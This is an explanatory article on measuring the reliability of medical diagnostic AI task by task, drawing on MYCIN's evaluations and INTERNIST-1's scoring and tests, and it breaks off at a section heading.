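# Measuring the reliability of medical AI task by task: lessons from earlier diagnostic software

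## Why measure medical AI task by task?

A diagnostic program is software that takes facts about a patient and proposes diagnoses, tests or treatment. Physicians and computer scientists have built such programs since the 1960s, but most never became part of ordinary medical work. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, observed that articles on the subject often opened with a disclaimer that no system was in widespread use despite many years of research and millions of dollars. Miller accepted this as true of any single system, but thought it misleading about the state of the art. In 2021, *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* described these programs in its introduction as still outside routine practice, with no reported effect on patient outcomes.

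The newest diagnostic programs run on language models. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers first train the model to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it with example answers and human ratings. Little in that procedure is specific to medicine. The same model will draft a discharge letter and answer a parent who asks whether to call an ambulance, and nothing about how it is built makes it equally good at both.

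High marks in medical examinations are not enough to show that a language model is ready for clinical use. Language models do very well in American medical licensing examinations, but Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) compares judging clinical readiness from such marks to judging a driver from a written test on traffic rules. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) similarly objects that many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow or controlled tests that lack the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care.

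### One patient, seven subtasks

A woman of 58 comes to an emergency department with pressure in her chest. The American *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of such visits in the United States at more than 6.5 million a year. Only 5.1% of these patients have an acute coronary syndrome, a category that includes heart attacks and other sudden losses of blood flow to the heart. More than half have nothing wrong with the heart.

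A clinician first takes the history, asking what the pain feels like, when it started, where it spreads, what brings it on or relieves it, and what other symptoms came with it. The answers do much to narrow down the cause. Pressure that builds over a few minutes suggests a heart problem, while a sudden ripping pain that runs into the back suggests a tear in the aorta. The clinician also examines the patient. Software that works on text cannot do this, but it can use the findings.

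Clinicians judge urgency at the same time. At this point they need to know only whether she can wait, not exactly what she has. *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), a summary of the guideline for family physicians, sets a target of ten minutes from arrival for an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The conditions that cannot wait include a heart attack, a torn aorta, a clot in the lungs and a ruptured gullet, and Gulati and colleagues warn that the severity of the pain is a poor guide to them.

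The next task is to list the conditions that could explain the patient's findings, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Her list might include a heart attack, acid reflux and a strained muscle. Doctors use the list to choose tests, such as a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. More testing is not always better, and the guideline advises against urgent tests for coronary disease in patients at low risk. Doctors themselves find this step hard. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) cites a survey in which primary care clinicians felt unsure about ordering laboratory tests in roughly 15% of diagnostic encounters.

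To settle the diagnosis, the clinician narrows the list of candidates, then checks whether the leading one explains all the findings and fits the patient. If it does not, the clinician goes back for more information. Treatment can start before the diagnosis is certain, and the patient's response is further evidence, though it can mislead. For example, nitroglycerin, a drug for heart pain, also relieves spasms of the esophagus, so relief does not prove that the pain came from the heart. Finally, the clinician writes up the case for the next clinician to rely on.

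Each of these subtasks, meaning separable steps of medical work, can go wrong in its own way.

| Subtask | An error that could befall this patient |
|---|---|
| Taking the history | Nobody asks whether the pain spreads to her back |
| Judging urgency | She sits in the waiting room during a heart attack |
| Listing possible diagnoses | The list leaves out a torn aorta |
| Choosing tests | She gets no troponin test, or a scan she did not need |
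| Settling the diagnosis | Relief from nitroglycerin passes for proof of heart disease |
| Treating | She receives a blood thinner while her aorta is torn |
| Writing it up | The note gives the wrong dose for one of her regular drugs |

The division into seven tasks is for convenience. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, working with 29 clinicians, sorted medical work into 121 tasks for a test suite called MedHELM. Stanford HAI describes categories, such as administration and research assistance, that this patient would never see. A finer division gives more precise answers but needs far more testing.

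### The basic measures

To score a program on any subtask, testers need cases and answers. The cases are often vignettes, which are written case summaries that stand in for real patients. The answers they score against are called the reference standard, and its quality varies a good deal. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that range from diagnostic codes already in a patient's chart to the consensus of an expert panel. The standard also varies by subtask. Blood tests and imaging can show whether the woman had a heart attack. History-taking has no such test, so its standard has to be a list of questions that experts think a clinician should have asked.

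Vignettes are inexpensive and repeatable, but they can overstate a model's diagnostic ability. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes the usual vignette as giving symptoms in conventional order and events in sequence, with hardly any irrelevant detail. The model therefore doesn't have to take the history itself. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this by presenting 333 cases both as a complete written intake and as a simulated patient whom the model had to question. DeepSeek-v4-pro's diagnostic accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower in conversation. GPT-5.4's was 12.9 points higher, probably because the interactive version also let it order tests. A vignette score can therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

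Two numbers describe a test for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is having a heart attack. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Clinicians and patients want to know how likely a flagged person is to be ill. Neither number gives this probability, called the positive predictive value, because it also depends on how common the condition is.

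Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of people have the disease. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the program flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are well, but the program wrongly flags 10% of these, or 990. That makes 1,080 flagged people, of whom 90 are ill: about 8%. As a formula, with p for the share of people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

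If only the population changed, the same program would be right in about 33% of its alarms among emergency patients with chest pain, 5.1% of whom have an acute coronary syndrome. In a set of vignettes where half the cases have the disease, it would be right in 90% of its alarms. That 90% would be calculated correctly, but it would mislead an emergency department that relied on it. Doctors make a similar error without software. The National Academies give the example of taking a false positive HIV test in a low-risk patient as proof of infection.

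Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even worse when a condition is rare. McKinney and colleagues point out that if 5% of medical notes record a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

### What an average hides

Averaging over subtasks causes the same problem. The scores below are the percentage of cases that each of two hypothetical systems gets right.

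| Subtask | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 99 | 71 |
| Wording the note | 71 | 99 |
| Each of the other five | 90 | 90 |
| Average of all seven | 88.6 | 88.6 |

In an emergency department that sees 10,000 people with chest pain, about 510 will have an acute coronary syndrome. System A would miss about 5 of them and System B about 148. System A would also produce 2,900 badly worded notes. These are a nuisance, but a clinician who has just seen the patient can correct them. If software wrongly gives a patient with a heart attack low priority, there may be no one in a position to notice the mistake.

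A stricter summary does not help. One could ask how often a system gets all seven steps right. If errors on different steps are independent, that is the product of the seven scores, and it comes to about 42% for both systems. To tell them apart, one needs a failure profile: a table that gives, for each subtask, how often the system fails, in what way, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the error. (Filling in such a table raises problems of its own, among them how many cases it takes to bound a rare failure and whether a system's stated confidence means anything.)

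Real systems show the same kind of gap. Fang and colleagues scored the steps of each simulated consultation separately. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and raised 89.9% of the topics that clinicians had marked as essential to ask about. But it completed all the required actions, such as ordering tests, in only 44.1% of cases, and met every requirement in 29.4%. Reporting only the first or the last figure would lead readers to overrate or underrate the model. The last figure is strict by design, since one omitted test fails a case just as a wrong diagnosis does, and it depends on the case authors being right about which actions were necessary. But a correct diagnosis after a skipped test may be a lucky guess, which measuring diagnostic accuracy alone would not reveal.

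Models can also fail more often on the important parts of a task than on the trivial ones. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), three models met 80 to 90% of the trivial criteria, which carried the lowest weight, but only 32 to 42% of those rated critical. The evidence is thin, with only five cases and ten trivial criteria. The models also did about as badly on criteria of middling weight as on critical ones, so the results don't show a steady decline with importance. Even so, an unweighted average would have counted trivial and critical successes equally.

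Measuring by subtask also has a limit, because each step depends on the ones before it. A question that nobody asked leaves a gap in the differential diagnosis, which leads to the wrong test. A program that chooses tests perfectly from a complete history may choose badly from a history it took itself. History-taking does seem to be a weak point. In *InclusionMed* (2026), gathering and clarifying information ranked last of eight categories for seven of the ten leading models, and *AIPatient Arena* (2026) lists repetitive questions and neglect of past illnesses among the recurrent failures in simulated consultations. Evaluators therefore need to test the whole sequence as well as each step.

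### Model, product and use

If the hospital wants software to help judge how urgent the woman's case is, it could test the language model by itself on vignettes, or test the product that a company has built around the model. It could also test what happens when a nurse at the front desk, or the woman herself at home, uses that product.

A model can behave quite differently from a product built on it, because the product adds standing instructions, a search through medical records or guidelines, input and output filters, and connections to other software. Lin notes that such additions can turn the same model into qualitatively different systems. According to Stanford HAI, some models scored badly in early MedHELM results because they declined sensitive medical questions or ignored the required answer format. A product's instructions might prevent or cause such failures, depending on how carefully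 they are written. Even an unchanged product can answer the same question differently, because the software picks each token partly at random. The developer may also update the model. McKinney and colleagues therefore advise testers to fix the version and run each case repeatedly.

A product can also fail because of how people use it. The woman at home may type "heartburn" and leave out the sweating, so a product that handles complete vignettes well never receives the fact that matters. The nurse may ignore a correct warning because she has learned over many shifts that two alarms in three are false. Testing the model or the product alone would reveal neither failure. McKinney and colleagues describe how testers can approach real use in stages. They start with scores on past cases, move to silent deployment, in which software runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output, and then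 compare the software with ordinary care in a randomised trial. Few evaluations of language models have gone far through these stages. A review in the medical journal *JAMA*, cited by Stanford HAI, found that only 5% used real patient data.

### Two questions

Developers have built diagnostic programs for some sixty years and have tested many of them carefully. Some programs did well in formal tests but still found few users. The first question is therefore which tests predicted later use, and whether the programs failed for medical or other reasons.

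The second question is what a permission should cover. It could cover a specific task, so a hospital might let a system draft notes under a doctor's supervision but forbid it to rank patients by urgency. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, with evidence matched to what the software may do. Their lowest level includes explaining what an MRI scan is. Higher levels include extracting a list of drugs from a discharge note, advising whether a given patient should have an MRI, and drafting the order for a clinician to sign. One language model could do all of these, but the evidence needed to let it explain a scan would not be enough to let it draft an order.

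The alternative is to license the whole system. The case for this is that the subtasks depend on one another and that a general-purpose model cannot be divided into licensed and unlicensed parts. A nurse using a tool to draft notes can also ask it whether her patient is having a heart attack, and it will probably answer. Licensing by task makes sense only if failures differ between subtasks, testers can measure the difference, and the limits hold once people use the software.

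## How was MYCIN tested?

MYCIN was a diagnostic program that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with severe infections. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s and tested it three times, with each new test correcting faults in the previous one. The program did well, but no hospital ever used it in routine care. The group published the tests' faults along with the scores, so its papers also show how hard it is to tell whether medical advice is right.

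### What the program did

Doctors have to choose a treatment for a bloodstream infection before they know which organism is causing it. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) explains that a specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the organism takes 24 to 48 hours or longer. Doctors also often prescribed antibiotics badly. The paper cites an estimate that one American in four received penicillin in a single year, and that almost 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

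MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and eventually 450. For example, if the patient has a bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then the organism may be *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium. This rule includes the number 0.7 to show how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Davis and colleagues derived such numbers from probability theory but warn that they are not probabilities.

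The program reasoned backwards from a goal, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's later book, calls backward chaining. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules that could name one, then tried to establish whether their conditions held by using other rules or asking the doctor. In a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man, it listed six possible organisms and recommended two drugs that together covered all six.

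### The first two tests

By 1973 the team had run perhaps a hundred cases of bloodstream infection through MYCIN, correcting the rules whenever a problem appeared. The physicians on the project were increasingly impressed. But according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, the group did not want to rely on anecdotes, as critics said other work in medical computing had done. Edward Shortliffe, who was writing his dissertation on MYCIN, therefore designed a formal test and reported it in 1974.

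Five faculty members and fellows in infectious diseases at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. Each ran the first case through MYCIN and read printouts of the other 14. The printouts included separate questions about whether the patient needed treatment, whether an organism from a culture mattered, which organism it was, and which drugs to give, as well as a question about the consultation as a whole. This was an early test by subtask, but *The Problem of Evaluation* reports only an overall approval rating of just under 75%, so readers can't tell whether MYCIN was worse at identifying organisms or at choosing drugs.

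The reviewers complained that they could not assess a patient properly from a printout, and wondered how the program could. They also knew that a computer had produced the advice, and the team saw signs that they judged it differently, and perhaps more strictly, than a colleague's advice. Critics added that reviewers from the hospital where MYCIN was developed might share the local habits reflected in its advice, since prescribing customs and bacterial resistance vary by region.

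In the mid-1970s the team tried again with ten reviewers, five of them from outside Stanford. This time the reviewers received a small fee and copies of 15 patients' charts up to the moment of decision. Some still took more than a year to return their booklets. Approval was again about 75%, even though the team had considerably refined the rules. The reviewers still knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

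Both studies used expert opinion as the reference standard. The team had considered and rejected two alternatives: the organism that the laboratory eventually found and the patient's recovery. If MYCIN recommended drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the culture grew a rare fifth that no expert would have expected, it would be hard to call the advice wrong. Recovery is also a poor guide, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others improve despite the wrong one. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if the experts turned out to be mistaken.

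MYCIN's developers had hoped that a majority of experts would approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. MYCIN twice scored near 75%, but nobody knew whether it was falling short or whether that was as high as anyone could score, because no human had taken the same test.

### The blinded meningitis study

The third test dealt with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a design that mixed MYCIN's prescriptions with those of human prescribers and concealed which were the program's.

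A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The team wrote a summary of each case that stopped before treatment began, and ran MYCIN on the facts in the summary. The same summaries went to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor still in hospital training) and a medical student. They could use any textbook and take as long as they liked. Each case therefore had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, eight from the people at Stanford, and the treatment the patient had received.

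Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw them in random order and a uniform format, and were not told that one prescriber was a computer program. They first wrote down their own choice of treatment, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each judge rated ten prescriptions for each of ten cases, which gave 800 ratings in total.

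| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were favourable | Cases (of 10) in which a majority approved | Cases (of 10) in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
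| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, and the study used only ten cases, so the results are better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. The student's low score suggests that the judges could tell weak prescribing from strong.

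The last column of the table uses a different standard, whether the treatment would have worked against the organism eventually identified. MYCIN's treatment met this standard in every case. So did the treatment that the patients actually received, but their doctors achieved this by giving several broad antibiotics at once. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Covering the organism is too easy a test on its own, since a doctor can pass it by prescribing nearly everything. Five of the seven misses by human prescribers concerned tuberculous meningitis, where one subtle clue was that the symptoms had lasted for a week before admission. Yu and colleagues say MYCIN succeeded partly because it checked risk factors systematically and never left out a rare disease.

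MYCIN's recommendation did not get majority approval in three cases. Each time it had recommended penicillin alone, and many or most of the judges wanted a second drug until the organism was known. In one case, four judges prescribed penicillin alone themselves, while the other four combined it with another antibiotic and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. MYCIN's choice would have covered the organism in all three cases. The judges were objecting to a risk, but the approval rate does not distinguish that objection from a failure to recognise the disease, so a failure profile would need to list the two separately.

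The new design removed any prejudice against computers and supplied human scores for comparison. The disease, the cases and the judges had also changed, so the results do not show how much such prejudice had lowered MYCIN's earlier scores.

The study also covered only one subtask, choosing drugs from a complete written summary. It did not assess MYCIN's advice on further diagnostic tests, or whether a busy doctor would have given the program the same facts. The scores also don't estimate how MYCIN would have done with ordinary admissions. Yu and colleagues say the physician chose the cases to be difficult and varied, and they thought routine cases would have produced more agreement among the judges. The book's final chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, instead describes the cases as randomly selected.

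### How far the experts agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, checked the 800 ratings for consistency. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that in 15 ratings a judge had rejected a prescription identical to the judge's own, and in another 22 a judge had given different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. These 37 demonstrable inconsistencies made up 4.6% of the ratings. The form may have caused some of them because it showed the doses. The team had asked the judges to rate only the choice of drug, but some seem to have marked prescriptions down for the dose.

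Disagreement between judges was a much bigger problem. Two of them, picked at random, agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. To see how low this is, note that 428 of the 800 ratings, or 53.5%, were favourable. Two people who ignored the cases and approved prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time:

0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

If a verdict requires at least six of the eight judges to agree, the panel reached no verdict on 53 of the 100 prescriptions.

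Letsinger looked for a pattern in the judges' disagreement that the team could correct for. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across cases and prescribers, so a few odd ones did not cause it. Judges with similar approval rates agreed with each other no more often than the rest, so differences in leniency did not explain the disagreement either. Some judges formed loose clusters, as if they belonged to different schools of thought, but this accounted for little. One objection to the 59% figure is that a few disputes could weigh heavily in it. When several prescribers chose the same treatment, two judges who differed over it counted as disagreeing several times, and the ten prescribers produced an average of only 4.2 distinct treatments per case.

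Letsinger also scored the judges as if they had been prescribers. In 71 of 80 instances, a judge's own choice matched one of the ten prescriptions, so the other judges had already rated it. The judges' mean score was 69.9%, and half of them outscored every original prescriber. Even these scores may be too high, because nothing prevented a judge from reading the ten prescriptions before writing down a choice.

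These results make the original 90% target look unreachable, at least for hard cases. The target was for majority approval, and by that measure the faculty specialists averaged 44% and no prescriber exceeded 70%. *The Problem of Evaluation* accepts that the target may have been unrealistic, because even faculty specialists received at best 70 to 80% approval. That range fits the outside judges better than the Stanford faculty, none of whom scored above 62.5% in the published results.

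An approval rate therefore means little unless human experts have taken the same test. MYCIN's rate looked disappointing on its own but respectable next to the human scores. The comparison showed that experts objected to MYCIN's advice about as often as they objected to each other's, but it could not show that the advice was right.

Disagreement among judges also makes it harder to distinguish good advice from bad. If judges agreed no more often than they disagreed, every prescriber would tend to get about four approvals out of eight, and a poor program would score much like a good one. This makes it easier to show that software is comparable to experts when the experts disagree. The meningitis panel could distinguish a student from the faculty, but it might well have missed a smaller difference that mattered to patients.

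### Nine stages from design to release

Drawing on its experience, the team set out nine stages that a medical program should pass through. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends that developers state at the start how they will measure success, a step it says designers commonly ignored.

| Stage | What happens | Did MYCIN reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design, with long-range goals | Yes |
| 2 | First prototype, to show that the idea is feasible | Yes |
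| 3 | Refinement using informal test cases | Yes |
| 4 | Formal test of the program's advice | Yes, three times |
| 5 | Formal test of whether the intended users accept it | No |
| 6 | Extended service in a trial setting | No |
| 7 | Studies of its usefulness on a large scale | No |
| 8 | Changes that allow wide distribution | No |
| 9 | General release, with plans for maintenance | No |

Many programs never got past the third stage. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program, are the chapter's only main examples of systems that had reached the fourth.

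Testing in this order is meant to isolate the cause of a failure. If a program gives good advice in a formal test and its users then reject it, the developers can look for the cause in its wording, speed or equipment. This assumes that the advice stays good when users supply the facts, but the meningitis study had used carefully prepared summaries. MYCIN did not catch every impossible answer. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered amniotic fluid as the source of a male patient's culture, as a trick, and the program accepted it.

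A new rule that corrects one case may interact with older rules and cause errors in cases that the program used to handle well. The team advised developers to keep a library of old cases and rerun them after each change. A hospital could do the same whenever a developer updates a language model.

The team also recommended testing small changes to a program's settings. When two members varied the numbers attached to MYCIN's rules over a wide range, the program's decisions in the meningitis cases hardly changed, so the content of the rules evidently mattered more than the exact numbers.

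### Why MYCIN stopped at the fourth stage

The team planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped developing the program in 1978, the year before the blinded study was published. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the book, explains that the team expected doctors to reject the program for mundane reasons, however good its advice.

Doctors generally chose antibiotics poorly but seemed satisfied with their own choices. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine that was slow when busy, and a consultation could have taken half an hour or more.

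Some of this resulted from an early decision. The founders first planned a program that would use data from three hospital computers to monitor prescriptions and warn about unsuitable ones. They instead built one that asked the doctor questions, which spared them the work of linking those computers but left it to future users.

MYCIN also faced obstacles that had little to do with doctors' habits. Two of the physicians who supplied its medical knowledge were leaving Stanford. The National Institutes of Health paid for the first three years, but after that the team found funds only for the project's computer science. MYCIN dealt mainly with bloodstream infections and meningitis, too narrow a range to justify the expensive computer it needed. The researchers had also lost enthusiasm for putting it into practice and preferred to work on the flaws they had found in its design.

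Because the team skipped the fifth stage, it never tested its belief that doctors would have rejected MYCIN. The team's next program, ONCOCIN, offers some indirect support for that belief. ONCOCIN advised on cancer chemotherapy. It replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and needed only five to seven minutes at a terminal. It went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in May 1981. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that the team had been naive to think a proven need and good performance would be enough for doctors to adopt a new tool.

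MYCIN's knowledge soon went out of date. Within five years after its development ended, a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections. A hospital that had installed MYCIN because of the blinded study would by then have needed to update the program's rules and test its advice again.

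## What did tests of the general diagnostic programs find?

MYCIN advised on only a few kinds of infection. During the same decade, a team at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for all of internal medicine, the branch that treats adult illness without surgery. Its successor, QMR, and three rivals, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, had the same subtask, which was to list the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. In most tests on difficult cases, the right disease appeared somewhere on the list between half and three-quarters of the time. Some misses came from faulty reasoning, and others happened because nobody had yet added the disease to the program.

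### How INTERNIST-1 reached a diagnosis

Jack Myers, a physician famous for solving hard cases, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, founded the project. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the first version reasoned from the mechanisms of disease. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and it got stuck whenever a patient had two diseases or a symptom that fitted neither. The team abandoned that version after a year.

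Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe the simpler method that replaced it. Each disease had a profile, a list of the symptoms, signs, test results and background facts that doctors had reported in patients with that disease. By 1982 the program held more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings. It used three kinds of number:

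- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests the disease. It works like a positive predictive value.
- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. It corresponds to sensitivity.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how badly the finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease.

Most of these numbers were judgments, because the medical literature seldom gave exact figures. The program converted them into points on a steep scale.

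| Number | Points gained when a finding on the profile is present (evoking strength) | Points lost when a finding on the profile is absent (frequency) | Points lost when a finding is present but not on the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

A disease's score was the points it gained minus both kinds of points it lost, plus a bonus if it was linked to a disease the program had already diagnosed in the same patient.

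Suppose a man has jaundice, a tender upper right abdomen, small spider-shaped blood vessels on his skin and a long history of alcoholism, but no fever. The two possible diagnoses are alcoholic hepatitis (liver inflammation caused by drinking) and a gallstone blocking the bile duct. The numbers for alcoholic hepatitis come from the one profile that Miller and colleagues printed in full, while those for the gallstone are invented.

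| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Gallstone (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholism | +10 (evoking strength 2) | −6 (unexplained, import 2) |
| Jaundice | +4 (evoking strength 1) | +20 (evoking strength 3) |
| Tender abdomen | +10 (evoking strength 2) | +10 (evoking strength 2) |
| Spider-shaped vessels | +10 (evoking strength 2) | −10 (unexplained, import 3) |
| No fever | −15 (frequency 4) | −7 (frequency 3) |
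| **Score so far** | **19** | **7** |
| Biopsy: Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells) | +20 (evoking strength 3) | −20 (unexplained, import 4) |
| Biopsy: a type of white blood cell invading the liver | +20 (evoking strength 3) | −20 (unexplained, import 4) |
| **Final score** | **59** | **−33** |

The program next decided whether the two diseases were alternatives or might both be present. It treated two diseases as alternatives if together they explained no more findings than one of them did alone. Alcoholic hepatitis alone explains all of this man's findings, so the program treated a gallstone as an alternative to it.

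INTERNIST-1 diagnosed the leading disease once its score was at least 90 points above that of its closest competitor. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it slightly exceeds the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease by itself. Before the biopsy the lead is only 12 points, so the program would ask questions to distinguish the two diseases. It would ask all the useful questions about history and physical signs before requesting expensive or invasive tests. After the biopsy the lead is 92 points, so it would diagnose the man with alcoholic hepatitis. If it ran out of useful questions before one disease led by enough, it usually listed the competing diseases in order of score without choosing one.

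The program accepted a diagnosis based on how far its score exceeded those of competing diseases, not on the score itself. If a disease had no competitors, the program accepted it immediately, even with a modest score. This made gaps in the program's knowledge dangerous, because a disease it didn't know about could never stop it from accepting the leading diagnosis.

After diagnosing a disease, the program set aside all the findings that disease could explain and started again on the rest. This let it diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted.

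### The 1982 test

The team tested INTERNIST-1 on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case records from the Massachusetts General Hospital. In each, an expert discusses a difficult case from a written account, and a pathologist then reveals the diagnosis. The team chose cases from 1969 because it had never run any from that year through the program, and it left the program's knowledge unchanged during the test.

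The team reviewed 42 cases but used only 19, because each of the other 23 had at least one major diagnosis that was missing from the program. This didn't surprise Miller and colleagues, who estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75% coverage, if a case involves three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all three is about 0.75³, or 42%.

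Leaving out cases with diagnoses the program didn't cover makes sense in a test of the scoring method, but a doctor with a puzzling patient can't know in advance whether the program covers the disease. In 55% of the cases that the team reviewed, INTERNIST-1 could not have found every major diagnosis because it didn't cover at least one of them. The excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the others.

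The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. A tentative answer counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top of the list.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total found, of 43** | **25 (58%)** | **28 (65%)** | **35 (81%)** |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses stated as definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
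| Wrong diagnoses offered tentatively | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found nearly as many diagnoses as the clinicians who had looked after the patients, but far fewer than the discussants. In 11 of its 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both had missed the diagnosis too. The discussants also stated more wrong diagnoses as definite than either the program or the clinicians did, which matters if a definite diagnosis leads straight to treatment.

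With only 19 cases, chance could easily explain the three-diagnosis gap between the program and the clinicians. The cases were also unusually hard, and each had already been written up in detail. Miller and colleagues warned against using such cases to approve a program for use on patients, and concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not yet reliable enough for clinical work.

### An early failure profile

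The team also traced the program's errors to their causes and sorted them into eight types, four in the knowledge base (the stored profiles and numbers) and four in the program that used it.

| Where the fault lay | Type of error | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Missing information | A profile lacks a finding that belongs there |
| Knowledge base | Incorrect information | A finding has the wrong number attached |
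| Knowledge base | No anatomy | The program can't work out which organ is pressing on the stomach |
| Knowledge base | No severity | A slightly low potassium level looks the same as a very low one |
| Program | No sense of time | All findings go into one list, whatever order they appeared in |
| Program | Scoring | The points favour the wrong disease |
| Program | No overview | The program handles connected problems one by one |
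| Program | Wrong attribution | The program credits a finding to a disease that did not cause it |

The most common error was wrong attribution, which happened six times. Once INTERNIST-1 had diagnosed a disease, it attributed every finding on that disease's profile to the disease. But the profiles included factors that make a disease more likely as well as its effects. For example, low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance in people with liver failure. In one case the program diagnosed the encephalopathy and attributed the low potassium to it, when it should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

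In another case, INTERNIST-1 could not determine whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the patient's stomach, and diagnosed liver cancer in someone with pancreatitis. It also counted related findings twice. People with too much of one form of bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) in their blood usually have it in their urine as well. The program awarded points for both, which biased it towards the most common explanation.

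This list is more useful to a developer than the score of 25 out of 43. An editor can add a missing finding to a disease profile in minutes, but adding knowledge of anatomy would mean redesigning the program. The list is only half of a failure profile, because it omits how much harm each error would have done and whether a doctor would have noticed it.

Pople then designed a successor that could handle time, anatomy and severity. It needed far more detailed knowledge, and Miller recalls Myers saying that he had already given the project ten years and did not have another hundred. Myers and Miller instead kept the existing profiles and built Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, for personal computers. An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, while QMR answered in seconds or minutes. Its designers meant it to support doctors' reasoning, not replace it.

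Even the simpler profiles took a lot of work. A contributor typically spent two to four weeks on one disease and read 50 to 250 articles. Contributors included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it. Over the decades, people spent about 50 person-years on the knowledge base. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3% a year. When the program got a case wrong, the team changed a profile only if the published evidence supported the change. This rule slowed improvement, but it kept the team from tuning the program to its own test cases.

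### Four programs and 105 cases
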